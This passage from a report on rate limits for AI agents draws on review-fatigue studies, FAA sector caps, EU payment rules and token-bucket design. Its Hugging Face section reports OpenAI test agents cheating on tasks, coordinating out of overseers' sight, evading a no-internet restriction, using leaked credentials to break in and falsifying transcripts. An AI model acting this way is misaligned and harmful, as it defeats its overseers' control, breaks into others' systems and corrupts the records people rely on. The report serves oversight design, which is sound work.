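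The study also does not establish that volume alone caused the thinner review. The company was adopting AI reviewers and automatic approval at the same time, and the figures on reviewers describe one firm without a comparison group. The firm was also an unusually favourable site, with no limits on what developers could spend on AI tools. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely than the others to receive human review, attracted about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Review became thinner across the whole company, and reviewers apparently did not give code less scrutiny because AI had written it.

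*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI-related projects from 224 organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use throughout the period. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor. Among the contributors that the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A project can therefore keep a high average review rate while the people with the most automated work receive the least review.

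### Permission prompts

Coding agents provide another measure, because many of them ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review. If two commands in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all commands, and someone who never reads the prompts approves 100%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do refuse some requests. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder, and they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

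Anthropic also ran an experiment that could distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

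Several things limit what a deployer can conclude from this. Anthropic published the result while announcing that an automated checker, auto mode, would replace most prompts by default, and the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may have had different tasks or worked differently from the rest. Anthropic had written in its earlier article that the checker was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

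The experiment also measured how many prompts people had already seen, and did not vary how fast the prompts came. If the total number of cases wears reviewers down, a cap on the hourly rate only postpones the decline. In the example, each reviewer handles 14 cases an hour at 70% utilisation and would reach 50 cases after about three and a half hours. Reviewers may last longer than that, because a three-minute review is different from a prompt that someone dismisses in a second, but a deployer has reason to limit cases per shift as well as per hour.

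Users who receive too many prompts may also stop reviewing them. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Slowing the agent would not have helped users who couldn't tell from the prompt what it was about to delete.

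Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. A deployer that relaxed its cap because reviewers had approved the last 500 actions might be mistaking fatigue for trust. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped checking each step so they could watch the work as a whole, which is a kind of oversight that approval counts would miss.

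### What time pressure does to error detection

Experiments can vary the available time directly. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of earlier research, describes an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen in which people tested software by hand. Under time pressure, they found fewer defects in total but more per hour, and both differences were statistically significant. In another experiment, Mäntylä and colleagues asked people to check written software requirements. Participants under pressure again found more defects for the time they spent. They also found fewer overall, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.342).

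Quick review catches more faults per hour, which is a serious argument for hurrying. Suppose agents produce 100 cases, ten of them faulty, and reviewers have time to check 50 carefully or all 100 quickly. If careful review catches 80% of faults and quick review catches 60%, reviewers will catch four faults by checking half the cases carefully and six by checking them all quickly. A team that can't control how much work arrives should therefore review quickly.

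A speed cap changes the comparison because it limits how many cases reviewers receive. If the agents produce only 50 cases, five of them are faulty, and careful review catches four. One fault gets through, compared with four when reviewers hurry through 100 cases. The deployer gets half the output with a quarter of the missed faults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does, which the experiments can't establish. The participants also reviewed prepared material for a limited time, rather than an agent's actions day after day.

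*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the rate at which radiologists examine images raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. If that is a risk per examination, twice as many examinations would lead to 2.5 times as many oversights. The article also cites research in which errors increased significantly when a radiologist read more than 20 CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis in a day. Neither number applies to checking refunds or code, but a deployer would need a similar daily threshold for its own reviewers.

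More time doesn't guarantee a better review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent whose work contained defects that produced no error message. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often didn't make the one check that would have exposed the defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the defect as on tasks where people tended to find it. A deployer therefore can't set the review time by asking reviewers whether they feel they have enough.

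Better tools can mislead in a similar way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. If such an interface cut the review in the example from three minutes to two, the formula would raise the cap from 21 actions an hour to 31.5. Each review would be no more accurate, so with 50% more actions, reviewers would miss about 50% more errors an hour.

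### Air traffic control

For decades, the United States has limited air traffic according to how much its controllers can handle. It divides its airspace into sectors, each under one controller or a small team. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assigns each sector a number of aircraft called the Monitor Alert Parameter. Software alerts the staff who manage traffic flow when it predicts that a sector will exceed its number.

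For many years the FAA derived the number from how long an average flight spent in the sector on weekdays between 7am and 7pm. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) lists the values, which include these:

| Average time in the sector | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5 |
| 6 minutes | 10 |
| 9 minutes | 15 |
| 12 minutes or more | 18 |

The pattern follows from a basic result of queueing theory, that the average number of aircraft present equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the time each one stays. Five aircraft that stay for three minutes, ten that stay for six and 15 that stay for nine all work out to 100 arrivals an hour, or 36 seconds of the controller's time for each. The other values up to 11 minutes fit the same rate after rounding. At 12 minutes the rule would give 20 aircraft, but the table stops at 18. A sector therefore had, in effect, a rate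 limit when aircraft crossed it quickly and a concurrency cap when they stayed longer.

Staff could adjust the number by up to three aircraft. Traffic managers and representatives of that area's controllers had to agree to any larger change. An equivalent rule for agents would give reviewers a say before anyone raised the cap.

The 1995 method, which relied on flight time, turned out to be too crude because it ignored how complex a sector's traffic was and how its workload changed over time. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) replaced the table with a model of controllers' workload, developed with the research organisation MITRE. Ten aircraft cruising in parallel need less attention than ten climbing and descending across one another's paths. A cap on the number of agent actions has the same weakness, since ten address corrections take less work to check than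 ten disputed refunds.

Under the current rules, in the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, staff can lower the number for storms, turbulence or a failed navigation aid, and raise it when conditions improve. They must look at least an hour ahead, and preferably one and a half to two and a half hours. For a red alert, they must tell the affected controllers what to expect and recommend a response. They do the same for a yellow alert if their analysis suggests that abnormal conditions will reduce the sector's ability to handle traffic.

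Traffic managers use the number to decide when to act. Exceeding it does not automatically close the sector. They can increase the spacing between aircraft on a route, send some flights around the sector or hold them on the ground before departure. The 2014 rules advised acting about an hour before a predicted overload, mainly when traffic would stay at or above the limit for a sustained period, usually more than five minutes. Managers need the warning because an aircraft in flight can't stop and wait. Most software agents can pause between actions, so a deployer can react later, but the deployer can also plan ahead for busy periods such as an invoice run at the end of the month.

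The emphasis on sustained overload matches the queueing calculation, in which a team with spare capacity soon clears a short burst of work. But a brief peak could still trigger the FAA's alerts. *Rethinking the Alert System for 15-Minute Intervals* (2014) explains that the software marked a whole 15-minute interval if the predicted number of aircraft exceeded the limit in its busiest minute. Traffic specialists objected that one minute doesn't represent the workload of the other 14. A deployer that paused its agents whenever the queue was briefly long would lose work for little benefit, though checking only daily averages would miss an overloaded afternoon.

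The FAA's rules describe the risk as a loss of efficiency and give no figure for how many errors the limits prevent. They are more useful as a model of how to manage a limit over time. Staff record every red alert, the staffing at the time and the action they took. They keep these records for 45 days and later review whether the action worked. If the same sector is overloaded at the same hour every day, they must look for a lasting fix, such as redrawing the sector or spreading out the traffic. A deployer whose agents reach their cap every morning could use a similar log to decide whether to hire another morning reviewer or move some of the work to the afternoon.

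## Choosing what to count and against whom

A cap of 21 actions an hour means little until the deployer decides what counts as an action. If the cap counts commands, an online shop's agent uses one of the 21 when it corrects a customer's address, and also uses one when it sends the database a single command that changes the delivery date on all 40,000 open orders. The deployer must also decide whether each agent gets its own 21 actions or all of the company's agents share them.

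### What each unit limits

Requests and tool calls are the easiest to count, because the software around an agent usually logs both. A request is one message to another program, and a tool call is one use of a tool, such as a search or a script. Most of the other units below are harder to count but more closely reflect the harm an agent could do.

| What the cap counts | Harm it limits | How an agent can stay under it and still do damage |
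|---|---|---|
| Requests | Overloaded services, and repeated mistakes if each request makes one change | Put 5,000 changes into one request |
| Tool calls | A loop in which the agent keeps retrying a step | Run one script that does the work of thousands of calls |
| Changes made | The number of records someone has to repair | Change one setting that affects everything, such as the tax rate on every invoice |
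| Irreversible actions | Lasting damage | Take an action that the deployer wrongly listed as reversible |
| Distinct people or systems reached | The spread of a fault | Charge the same customer 200 times |
| Money | Losses through payments | Sell stock below cost, or sign a contract whose bills arrive later |
| Running copies | The combined speed of agents working in parallel | Run one very fast copy, or start a new copy whenever one finishes |

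Even developers with no intent to evade the cap batch many changes into one request, because it is faster and cheaper. A tight cap on requests gives them another reason to do it. Reviewers then receive fewer but larger requests, which are harder to check. Counting the changes inside each request removes this added reason to batch. This is practical with many databases, where software can run a command provisionally, check how many records it altered, and undo it if the number exceeds the allowance.

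A count of changes still gives a wrong postcode the same weight as a wrong tax rate. The deployer can weight each kind of change differently, so that correcting a postcode uses one point of an hourly allowance and changing a tax rate uses 500. The weights will be guesses until someone measures how long each kind of mistake takes to find and repair.

A cap on irreversible actions works only if the deployer lists them correctly, which can be difficult. A deleted file, for example, is recoverable only while a backup exists.

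For emails, which are mostly harmless but can't be unsent, the number of different recipients is a better measure. The virus throttle counted something similar. Capping this number limits how far a mistake spreads. Tracking it can also provide a warning, since an agent that suddenly contacts many unfamiliar systems may have strayed from its task. The measure works poorly for research agents, which visit new websites all day.

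A spending limit counts only money spent. When Anthropic's vending-machine agent sold metal cubes below cost, money came in with every sale, so a cap on payments would not have detected the loss. The shop would have needed a minimum price or a cap on the total discount.

A concurrency cap has a similar gap. If the deployer allows 20 copies at a time and each one finishes within a minute, the agent can start 1,200 copies an hour. Counting how many copies start, as well as how many are running, closes that gap.

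Most deployers will need two or three caps together. Suppose the shop allows its agent 200 record changes an hour, contact with 50 different customers an hour, and €500 in refunds a day. The command that changes 40,000 orders exceeds the first limit. Under the second, a badly worded email reaches at most 50 people in an hour. An agent that keeps refunding the same customer might stay within both limits, but the third stops it at €500 a day.

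### Velocity caps on card payments

Card issuers combine counts in this way to limit fraud. A thief with a stolen card number may first test it with small purchases and then buy something expensive. If the issuer allows ten payments and €1,000 a day, the payment limit stops a series of €1 tests after the tenth, when the thief has spent only €10. The amount limit blocks a €1,500 purchase even if it is the first of the day. These caps reduce the loss but don't detect the theft, so a thief who knows both limits can still take €1,000 a day until someone notices.

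Under European Union law, a count determines when the payer must take part again. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the rules for strong customer authentication, which requires payers to prove their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

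The payment provider may skip this check for a remote payment of up to €30 if the payer has stayed within one of two limits since the last check. Either the previous payments add up to no more than €100, or there have been no more than five of them. For a series of €30 online purchases, the two limits work out as follows:

| Purchase since the last check | Already spent | Under the €100 limit | Under the five-payment limit |
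|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | €0 | No check needed | No check needed |
| 2nd | €30 | No check needed | No check needed |
| 3rd | €60 | No check needed | No check needed |
| 4th | €90 | No check needed | No check needed |
| 5th | €120 | Payer must authenticate | No check needed |
| 6th | €150 | | No check needed |
| 7th | €180 | | Payer must authenticate |

The €100 limit lets €120 through because it counts only the payments before the current one. *Contactless payments at point of sale*, from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which answers banks' questions about these rules, uses slightly stricter wording. It says the exemption applies if "less than five" payments have already gone through, or if all the payments together come to less than the monetary limit. On that wording, the payer would have to authenticate one purchase earlier, at the sixth under the count limit or the fourth under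 the monetary limit.

Which limit is stricter depends on the price. With €5 purchases, the regulation's sum limit would allow 21 before the payer had to authenticate again, while the number limit would allow only six. A provider can choose one limit at the outset and apply it throughout. It can also decide payment by payment, but the EBA's *Application of limits for Strong customer authentication (SCA) exemption* then requires it to check both limits and authenticate the payer as soon as either is reached. Checking both protects against many small payments as well as a few larger ones.

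Neither limit includes a period of time. Whether four €30 purchases take a second or a month, the sum limit requires the payer to authenticate again before the fifth. A daily limit resets at midnight even if nobody has looked at the day's payments, while these limits reset only when the payer authenticates. They therefore directly cap the number of actions between two human checks, and the deployer doesn't need to estimate how long a person will take to notice a fault.

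A deployer could apply the same idea to other work by making an agent stop after every 50 record changes until someone returns. But that person would have to look at the 50 changes. Under the EU rules, the payer sees the amount and recipient of the payment they are authenticating but doesn't have to review the earlier payments.

The regulation also requires that when a payer authorizes a batch of remote payments, the authentication code be specific to their total amount and to the named recipients. Changing either invalidates the code. Approval for a batch of agent actions could work the same way, so that approving 40 refunds totalling €800 would not authorize a 41st.

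Another choice is whether to count failed payments. An EBA answer allows providers to count only payments that the payer successfully initiated, though they may count others too. For an agent, it is safer to count failed attempts as well, because an agent that makes 300 rejected payments in a minute is clearly malfunctioning, even if it has done no financial damage yet.

These limits may change. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 the Council of the EU adopted its position on laws to replace the current payment rules, and that the European Parliament still had to adopt the laws.

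### Spending limits for agents

Several companies now offer payment limits designed for agents. They differ mainly in how often a person has to take part:

- Stripe, a payments company, can issue a single-use virtual card for the exact price of a purchase. Arvinte (2026), in *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that merchants dislike these cards because they can carry higher fees and complicate returns.
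- Mastercard's Agent Pay gives each agent its own token, a substitute for the card number. According to CoinGecko, a cryptocurrency data company, the token can carry restrictions such as a monthly cap, and the cardholder does not approve each payment.
- Mercury, a financial technology company, issues cards that an agent can use without approval for each purchase. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reports that the business sets the budget and the permitted merchants and spending categories, and that the agent cannot raise its own limit.
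- Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers limit the size of each trade and the total an agent trades in 24 hours. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) describes a third control, which stops the agent after the portfolio has lost a percentage that the customer chose. The agent can't trade again until the customer turns trading back on.

Coinbase's automatic stop counts harm rather than activity. With a 10% threshold, the agent stops when a $10,000 portfolio falls to $9,000, whether through one bad trade or 100. But it stops only after the loss has happened, and the holdings can keep losing value while the agent is idle. A falling market can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

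*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, recommends letting an agent search, compare and propose purchases, but leaving authorization and settlement to fixed rules. A language model can respond differently to the same instruction, whereas a payment system has to apply its rules the same way every time. Mercury's rule against an agent raising its own limit fits this design. An agent misled by a dishonest website may still propose a bad payment, but the rule will block any payment above the limit.

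A spending limit doesn't control what the money buys. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still buy something it wasn't authorized to buy. For example, if a manager authorizes a $900 printer and the agent spends $900 on headphones, it is still within the limit. Restricting the card by merchant category helps only partly, since one shop may sell both. Arvinte also reports that payment executives have seen agents buy from fake shops that never deliver. A $50 limit caps each such loss at $50 but doesn't prevent the purchase.

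### Whose count it is

Each of these limits applies to a card, a token, an agent or an account, and that choice can matter more than the size of the limit. In *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, the EBA told a bank that asked about family accounts that each payment instrument gets a separate allowance, but people who act for the account holder do not. Under the sum limit, a customer with three cards could therefore make 12 purchases of €30 without authenticating, for a total of €360.

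The EBA's *Application of the low-value contactless exemption* takes the same approach to payments in shops. A plastic card and its copy on a phone have separate counts, even though both draw on the same account.

The company that put that question to the EBA had a good argument for separate counts. If all the devices on an account shared one count, authenticating on any of them would reset it for all. A thief could keep using a stolen card as long as its owner, unaware of the theft, kept authenticating on a phone. The same problem would arise if a person approved one agent's work and this renewed the allowance of 20 others. A deployer can avoid this by keeping a count for each agent and another for the whole group. Approving one agent's work would reset only that agent's count, and the group's count would reset only after someone reviewed the group's work.

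Separate counts fail if an agent can create more of whatever is being capped. The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents* describes a commercial card that lets authorized agents create and manage payment instruments within rules set by the business. If the only rule were a limit of €100 per card, an agent that created 50 cards could spend €5,000. The business would also have to cap total spending or the number of cards.

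The same multiplication applies to actions. A person could probably follow a single agent capped at one action a minute, but 1,200 agents under the same cap can take 72,000 actions an hour. The three reviewers in the earlier example could keep up with 420 an hour, which, divided equally, would allow each agent one action every 2 hours and 51 minutes.

Dividing the allowance equally among the agents would waste much of it, because some agents would be idle while others waited. A shared pool of 420 actions an hour lets the busy agents use what the idle ones don't need, but one faulty agent could use up the whole pool in the first few minutes. The usual solution is to cap both the group and each agent, for example at 420 actions an hour for the group and 30 for any one agent.

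The shared cap has to cover everything that could multiply the count:

- Each account needs a cap, so that starting another agent under the same login adds nothing to the total.
- The deployer needs one across all its accounts, or it could double its allowance by opening a second account.
- Sub-agents have to draw on the allowance of the agent that started them. If an agent with 30 actions an hour starts five helpers, it might keep five actions and give five to each helper. The total stays at 30 however many further agents the helpers start.

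### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could find and exploit software weaknesses, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed count of what they did. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices over six days.

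OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. While looking for a way to cheat, they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software service. More than 50 agents were using this message board within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, five days after the first message, about 1,200 had taken part and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

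That is an average of about 58 messages per agent, or roughly a dozen a day for five days. Many agents were present for only part of that time, so they sent messages faster while active, but a cap of one message a minute would probably have stopped few of them. Under that cap, 1,200 agents could have sent 72,000 messages in an hour, about as many as they sent in five days.

Some agents were much more active than the average. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of assignments on the board during its active periods, and hundreds in total. A low cap might have slowed that agent, but the agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that began with the coordinator.

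A limit on sub-agents would not have covered this arrangement, because none of the agents had started another. OpenAI had launched them as separate runs, and they began to cooperate afterwards. Only a cap on everything OpenAI was running in these tests would have counted them together.

Their cooperation also made the agents more dangerous as a group than their separate activity would suggest. METR found that they reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some took part in experiments even though doing so risked failing their own tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly describes separate test runs pooling their work and computing power. Relying on a per-agent cap means assuming that 100 agents do at most 100 times the harm of one. If agents can share discoveries, that assumption is wrong, and the deployer has a reason to limit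 how many run at once even when each is slow.

OpenAI's limits also had to count the right activity. A cap on its official tool for communication between agents would have counted none of their messages, because the agents sent them through a service meant for installing software. A count of all traffic at that service would have included them. There had been a warning in early July, when an earlier wave of agent activity overloaded the same service and took it down.

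According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, many of the test runs used the same login for the service. A cap on that login would have limited all the agents in those runs together. But a shared login makes it harder to tell which agent did what, and it lets one agent use up the others' allowance. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work after the outage. Separate logins help investigators, but a cap on each login would then limit each agent separately, so the service would also need a cap on the total.

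The agents also used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, including 14 for Hugging Face accounts. Under a per-account limit, Hugging Face would have counted the agents' activity against 14 strangers and allowed the agents 14 times the limit for one account.

A deployer also can't rely on the agents' own records for the count. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A count kept by the service that receives the requests is harder for an agent to alter, although these agents had also gained control of some of the services they used.

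A speed cap probably would not have prevented the break-in. The agents were not allowed to use the internet at all, and they got around that limit. A few well-chosen actions mattered more than the total number. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents set up the July message board. Even limited to one action a minute, 1,200 agents could have taken about 19 million actions in that time.

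A shared cap might still have given the security team more time. OpenAI has since introduced software that monitors the agents' written reasoning, and estimates that it would have alerted the team more than a day before the breach. If the attack had needed the same number of actions at half the combined rate, the team would have had more than two days. OpenAI made its estimate in hindsight, about its own system. Its staff had also seen warnings before. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to one of these tests and to an earlier message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

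### Identifiers tied to a responsible party

A service can apply a shared cap only if it can tell which agents belong together. Within one company, the deployer can keep a list of its agents. An outside website receives only requests, so 1,200 agents using different accounts and network addresses may look like 1,200 unrelated visitors.

An agent identifier can link requests from different agents to the deployer they act for. An issuer checks who the deployer is, then provides a certificate, a digitally signed statement that the holder of a certain secret key acts for that deployer. The agent signs each request with its key. The website verifies the signature and adds the request to the deployer's count, however many agents the deployer runs. Certificates for sub-agents name the same deployer, so they share its allowance. If an agent misbehaves, the website's operator can block it and contact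 the deployer.

Payment companies already use part of this system. A Mastercard token belongs to one agent and one cardholder, so the bank can limit or cancel it without cancelling the card. If a customer gives an agent their card number instead, the agent's payments look much like the customer's own. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop this way. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, and accountability.

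Identifiers have several weaknesses. A thief who steals an agent's key can act in its deployer's name. A deployer who sets up ten companies may get ten allowances, unless the issuer checks who owns them. If every website sees the same identifier, the websites can combine their records, so a person whose agent looks up a medical condition, a divorce lawyer and a job vacancy could leave a trail that links all three. Giving the agent a different identifier for each website prevents this, but then nobody can enforce a cap across websites.

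### Anonymous rate-limited credentials

Cryptography can enforce a limit without revealing who is asking. With an anonymous rate-limited credential, a website can check that a visitor has stayed within an allowance without learning which visitor it is. Suppose the allowance is 100 requests a day at each website:

1. An issuer checks once that the applicant is entitled to a credential. It then signs a secret number that the applicant has chosen, using a method that keeps the number hidden from the issuer.
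2. For each request, the agent computes a tag from the secret, the website's name, the date and a counter between 1 and 100.
3. The agent attaches a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the website that the tag comes from a properly signed secret and a counter within the range, but reveals neither of them.
4. The website checks the proof and refuses any tag that it has already received that day.

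The tag is F(secret, website, date, *i*), where *i* runs from 1 to 100 and F is a function whose results look random to anyone without the secret. One secret gives only 100 different tags for each website and day, so a 101st request would have to repeat one. Because the tags look unrelated, the website can't tell whether two requests came from the same holder.

This limit holds however many agents share the credential. If a deployer copies it to 1,200 agents, they still have a combined 100 requests a day at that website. The deployer has to divide the counters among the agents, or two of them will produce the same tag and the website will refuse the second request. If each agent could get its own credential, the total would rise to 120,000 requests a day. The scheme therefore depends on the issuer giving each person or company only one credential, or a known number of them.

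The allowance also applies separately to each website, so an agent that visits 50 websites can make 5,000 requests a day. The websites could enforce a joint limit by leaving their names out of the tag and keeping a shared list of used tags, but they would all have to check that list before answering, and whoever ran it could see the overall traffic.

Anonymity makes it harder to respond to harm. A website operator who discovers a harmful request can't ask the deployer to stop the agent without knowing who the deployer is. The operator may not even be able to block the same credential holder's next request, although some designs make this possible. People could also sell or lend unused allowances, and operators would have difficulty noticing. The privacy is also imperfect, since network addresses, the timing of requests or an unusual search can identify the holder of an anonymous credential.

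Both systems make access depend on an issuer. Today a hobbyist can write a program that reads public web pages without asking anyone's permission. If websites required a credential, people without an accepted identity document, a bank account or a registered company might be unable to use an agent. An issuer could also refuse people for political or commercial reasons. Having several issuers would reduce that power, but a person could then multiply their allowance by getting a credential from each one, unless the issuers compared applicant lists.

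How much identification is reasonable depends on what the agent is doing. A website operator who only wants to stop one visitor from taking too much capacity doesn't need to know who is reading the site's public pages, so an anonymous credential is enough, and the operator could let occasional visitors in without one. A bank that moves money, or a company that lets an outside agent change its records, needs someone to contact when a payment or change is wrong, so the agent should carry an identifier that leads to a responsible person or organisation.

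## Building the limit and deciding what happens when it is reached

After choosing a unit and a rate, the deployer needs a limiter, the program that enforces them. If the cap is 21 actions an hour, the deployer still has to decide how many of those the agent may take at once and what happens when it requests a 22nd within the hour.

### Token buckets and windows

A token bucket holds up to *b* tokens and refills at rate *r*. Each action uses one token. The limiter stores only the number of tokens and the time of its last update. When the agent asks to act, the limiter adds the tokens that have accrued since that update, capping the total at *b*, and allows the action if at least one token is available.

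During any period *t*, the agent can spend whatever was in the bucket at the start, which is at most *b*, plus whatever arrives during the period, which is at most *rt*:

actions in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*

A token bucket with a capacity of 10 and a refill rate of one token a minute allows up to 70 actions in the first hour. An agent that keeps working gets only 60 in the second hour, because it has already used the initial 10 tokens and would have to stay idle to build up another burst.

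The exposure calculation should include the burst. Suppose a full bucket allows 10 actions and refills at one action per minute. If a person takes ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, the agent can take 20 actions in that time, 10 from the full bucket and 10 from the refill. The deployer should set the refill rate *r* based on how fast reviewers can check actions, and the bucket size *b* based on how many faulty actions it could tolerate all at once. If *b* is 1, the token bucket enforces a minimum interval between actions.

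A fixed window is simpler. The limiter counts actions from the start of each hour, refuses any after the 60th, and resets the count when the next hour begins. But an agent can take 60 actions just before 11:00 and 60 more just after, so 120 pass within a few seconds.

A sliding window closes that gap. The limiter records the time of every action and allows a new one only if fewer than 60 took place in the past 60 minutes. However, all 60 can still come at once.

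| Limiter | Most actions in one minute | In ten minutes | In an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, capacity 10, refill one a minute | 11 | 20 | 70 |
| Fixed window, 60 an hour | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Sliding window, 60 an hour | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The sliding window allows the fewest actions per hour, but if someone stops a fault within ten minutes, the token bucket allows only a third as many actions as the sliding window. A token bucket with a small capacity is usually the better choice for oversight. The deployer can add a sliding window over a day if reviewers also need a daily limit.

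Busy online services often use an approximate sliding window to save memory. At 11:15, for example, the limiter estimates the past hour's total by adding the actions since 11:00 to 75% of those between 10:00 and 11:00, which assumes the earlier actions were evenly spread. If an agent capped at 60 actions an hour took all 60 between 10:55 and 11:00, the limiter counts them as 45 and allows 15 more, bringing the true total for the past hour to 75. A cap at a human pace doesn't need this approximation, because storing 60 timestamps takes almost no memory.

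Three mistakes can defeat a token bucket that looks correct:

- If the bucket is full whenever the agent restarts, an agent that crashes and restarts every minute gets ten actions each time, or 600 an hour. The limiter should keep its count through a restart, or start with an empty bucket.
- If two copies of an agent check a shared bucket at the same moment, both may find the last token and spend it. The limiter has to check and subtract in a single step.
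- If 20 agents sit idle overnight, they can take 200 actions within seconds in the morning. When a tenth of those need review, three reviewers start the day with 20 minutes of work already waiting. A shared bucket for the group prevents this.

### What happens to the next action

The limiter can reject an action that exceeds the cap, queue it, delay it, or pause the agent and call a person.

The easiest way to handle an action over the limit is to reject it. The limiter returns an error, and the agent has to decide what to do next. Many programs try again. If 20 agents each retry once a second, they send 1,200 requests a minute. Retrying at this volume is called a retry storm. The cap still holds, but the requests can overload the limiter and fill the logs. They also waste money if each agent calls its model before each attempt.

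The usual remedy is for software to double its wait after each refusal, starting at one second. Twenty agents would then each retry five times in the first minute, for a total of 100 requests. Adding a random amount to each wait keeps the agents from retrying at the same time. The limiter's refusal can also include the time until the next token arrives.

Agents' tools may not properly handle a message saying that a limit has been reached. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. An example appears in nate's *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit* (2026), published by Zuplo, which sells rate-limiting software. Anthropic's Claude was looking through a busy project on GitHub and, after about two minutes, reached the site's limit of 5,000 requests an hour. It retried twice before reporting the error. According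 to the post, the MCP specification has no rule for the standard "too many requests" error, so some programs retry immediately and others give up.

A cap can also be too tight for the work to begin. In another case nate describes, a service from Amazon Web Services allowed about one request every 15 seconds, but a program had to send two in quick succession to connect. The second request failed, so the program treated the service as down. The problem was fixed in April 2026. Zuplo has a commercial interest in such stories, but a deployer can easily check for the same fault by counting the requests its agent needs for the smallest useful task.

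A language model may also look for another way to do what the limiter refused. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that agents try to accomplish their tasks "by any means". If an agent can't send an email through the company's mail tool, it might write a script that sends one. The cap has to cover both routes, and the refusal should make clear that the limit is deliberate, so the agent does not mistake it for a technical fault and try to work around it.

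Queueing avoids refusals, but actions may be out of date by the time they run. Suppose an agent produces 30 actions an hour under a cap of 21. The queue grows by nine an hour, so after eight hours it holds 72 actions, and the last of them will wait nearly three and a half hours. By then a colleague may have already refunded the customer, or the product may have sold out. Each queued action should have an expiry time, and before carrying out an action, the software should check that the reason for it still holds.

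Sometimes the newest request makes the older ones unnecessary. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs, a group of jobs that must run one at a time used to allow only one waiting job, which any newer job replaced. In May 2026, GitHub added an option to keep up to 100 jobs waiting (GitHub, 2026). Replacing the waiting job makes sense when each job publishes the latest version of a website, because nobody needs the versions in between. It would be a serious mistake for refunds, because each one is owed to a different customer.

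Delaying each action keeps the agent's work in order and gives it nothing to retry, but it can leave work half-finished. An agent moving stock between two warehouses may subtract 50 boxes from one and then wait almost three minutes before adding them to the other. The shop's records are wrong during the wait, and they stay wrong if a separate time limit ends the task before the boxes are added. An agent that needs several actions for one job should reserve all the tokens before it starts, or group the changes so that the database applies all of them or none.

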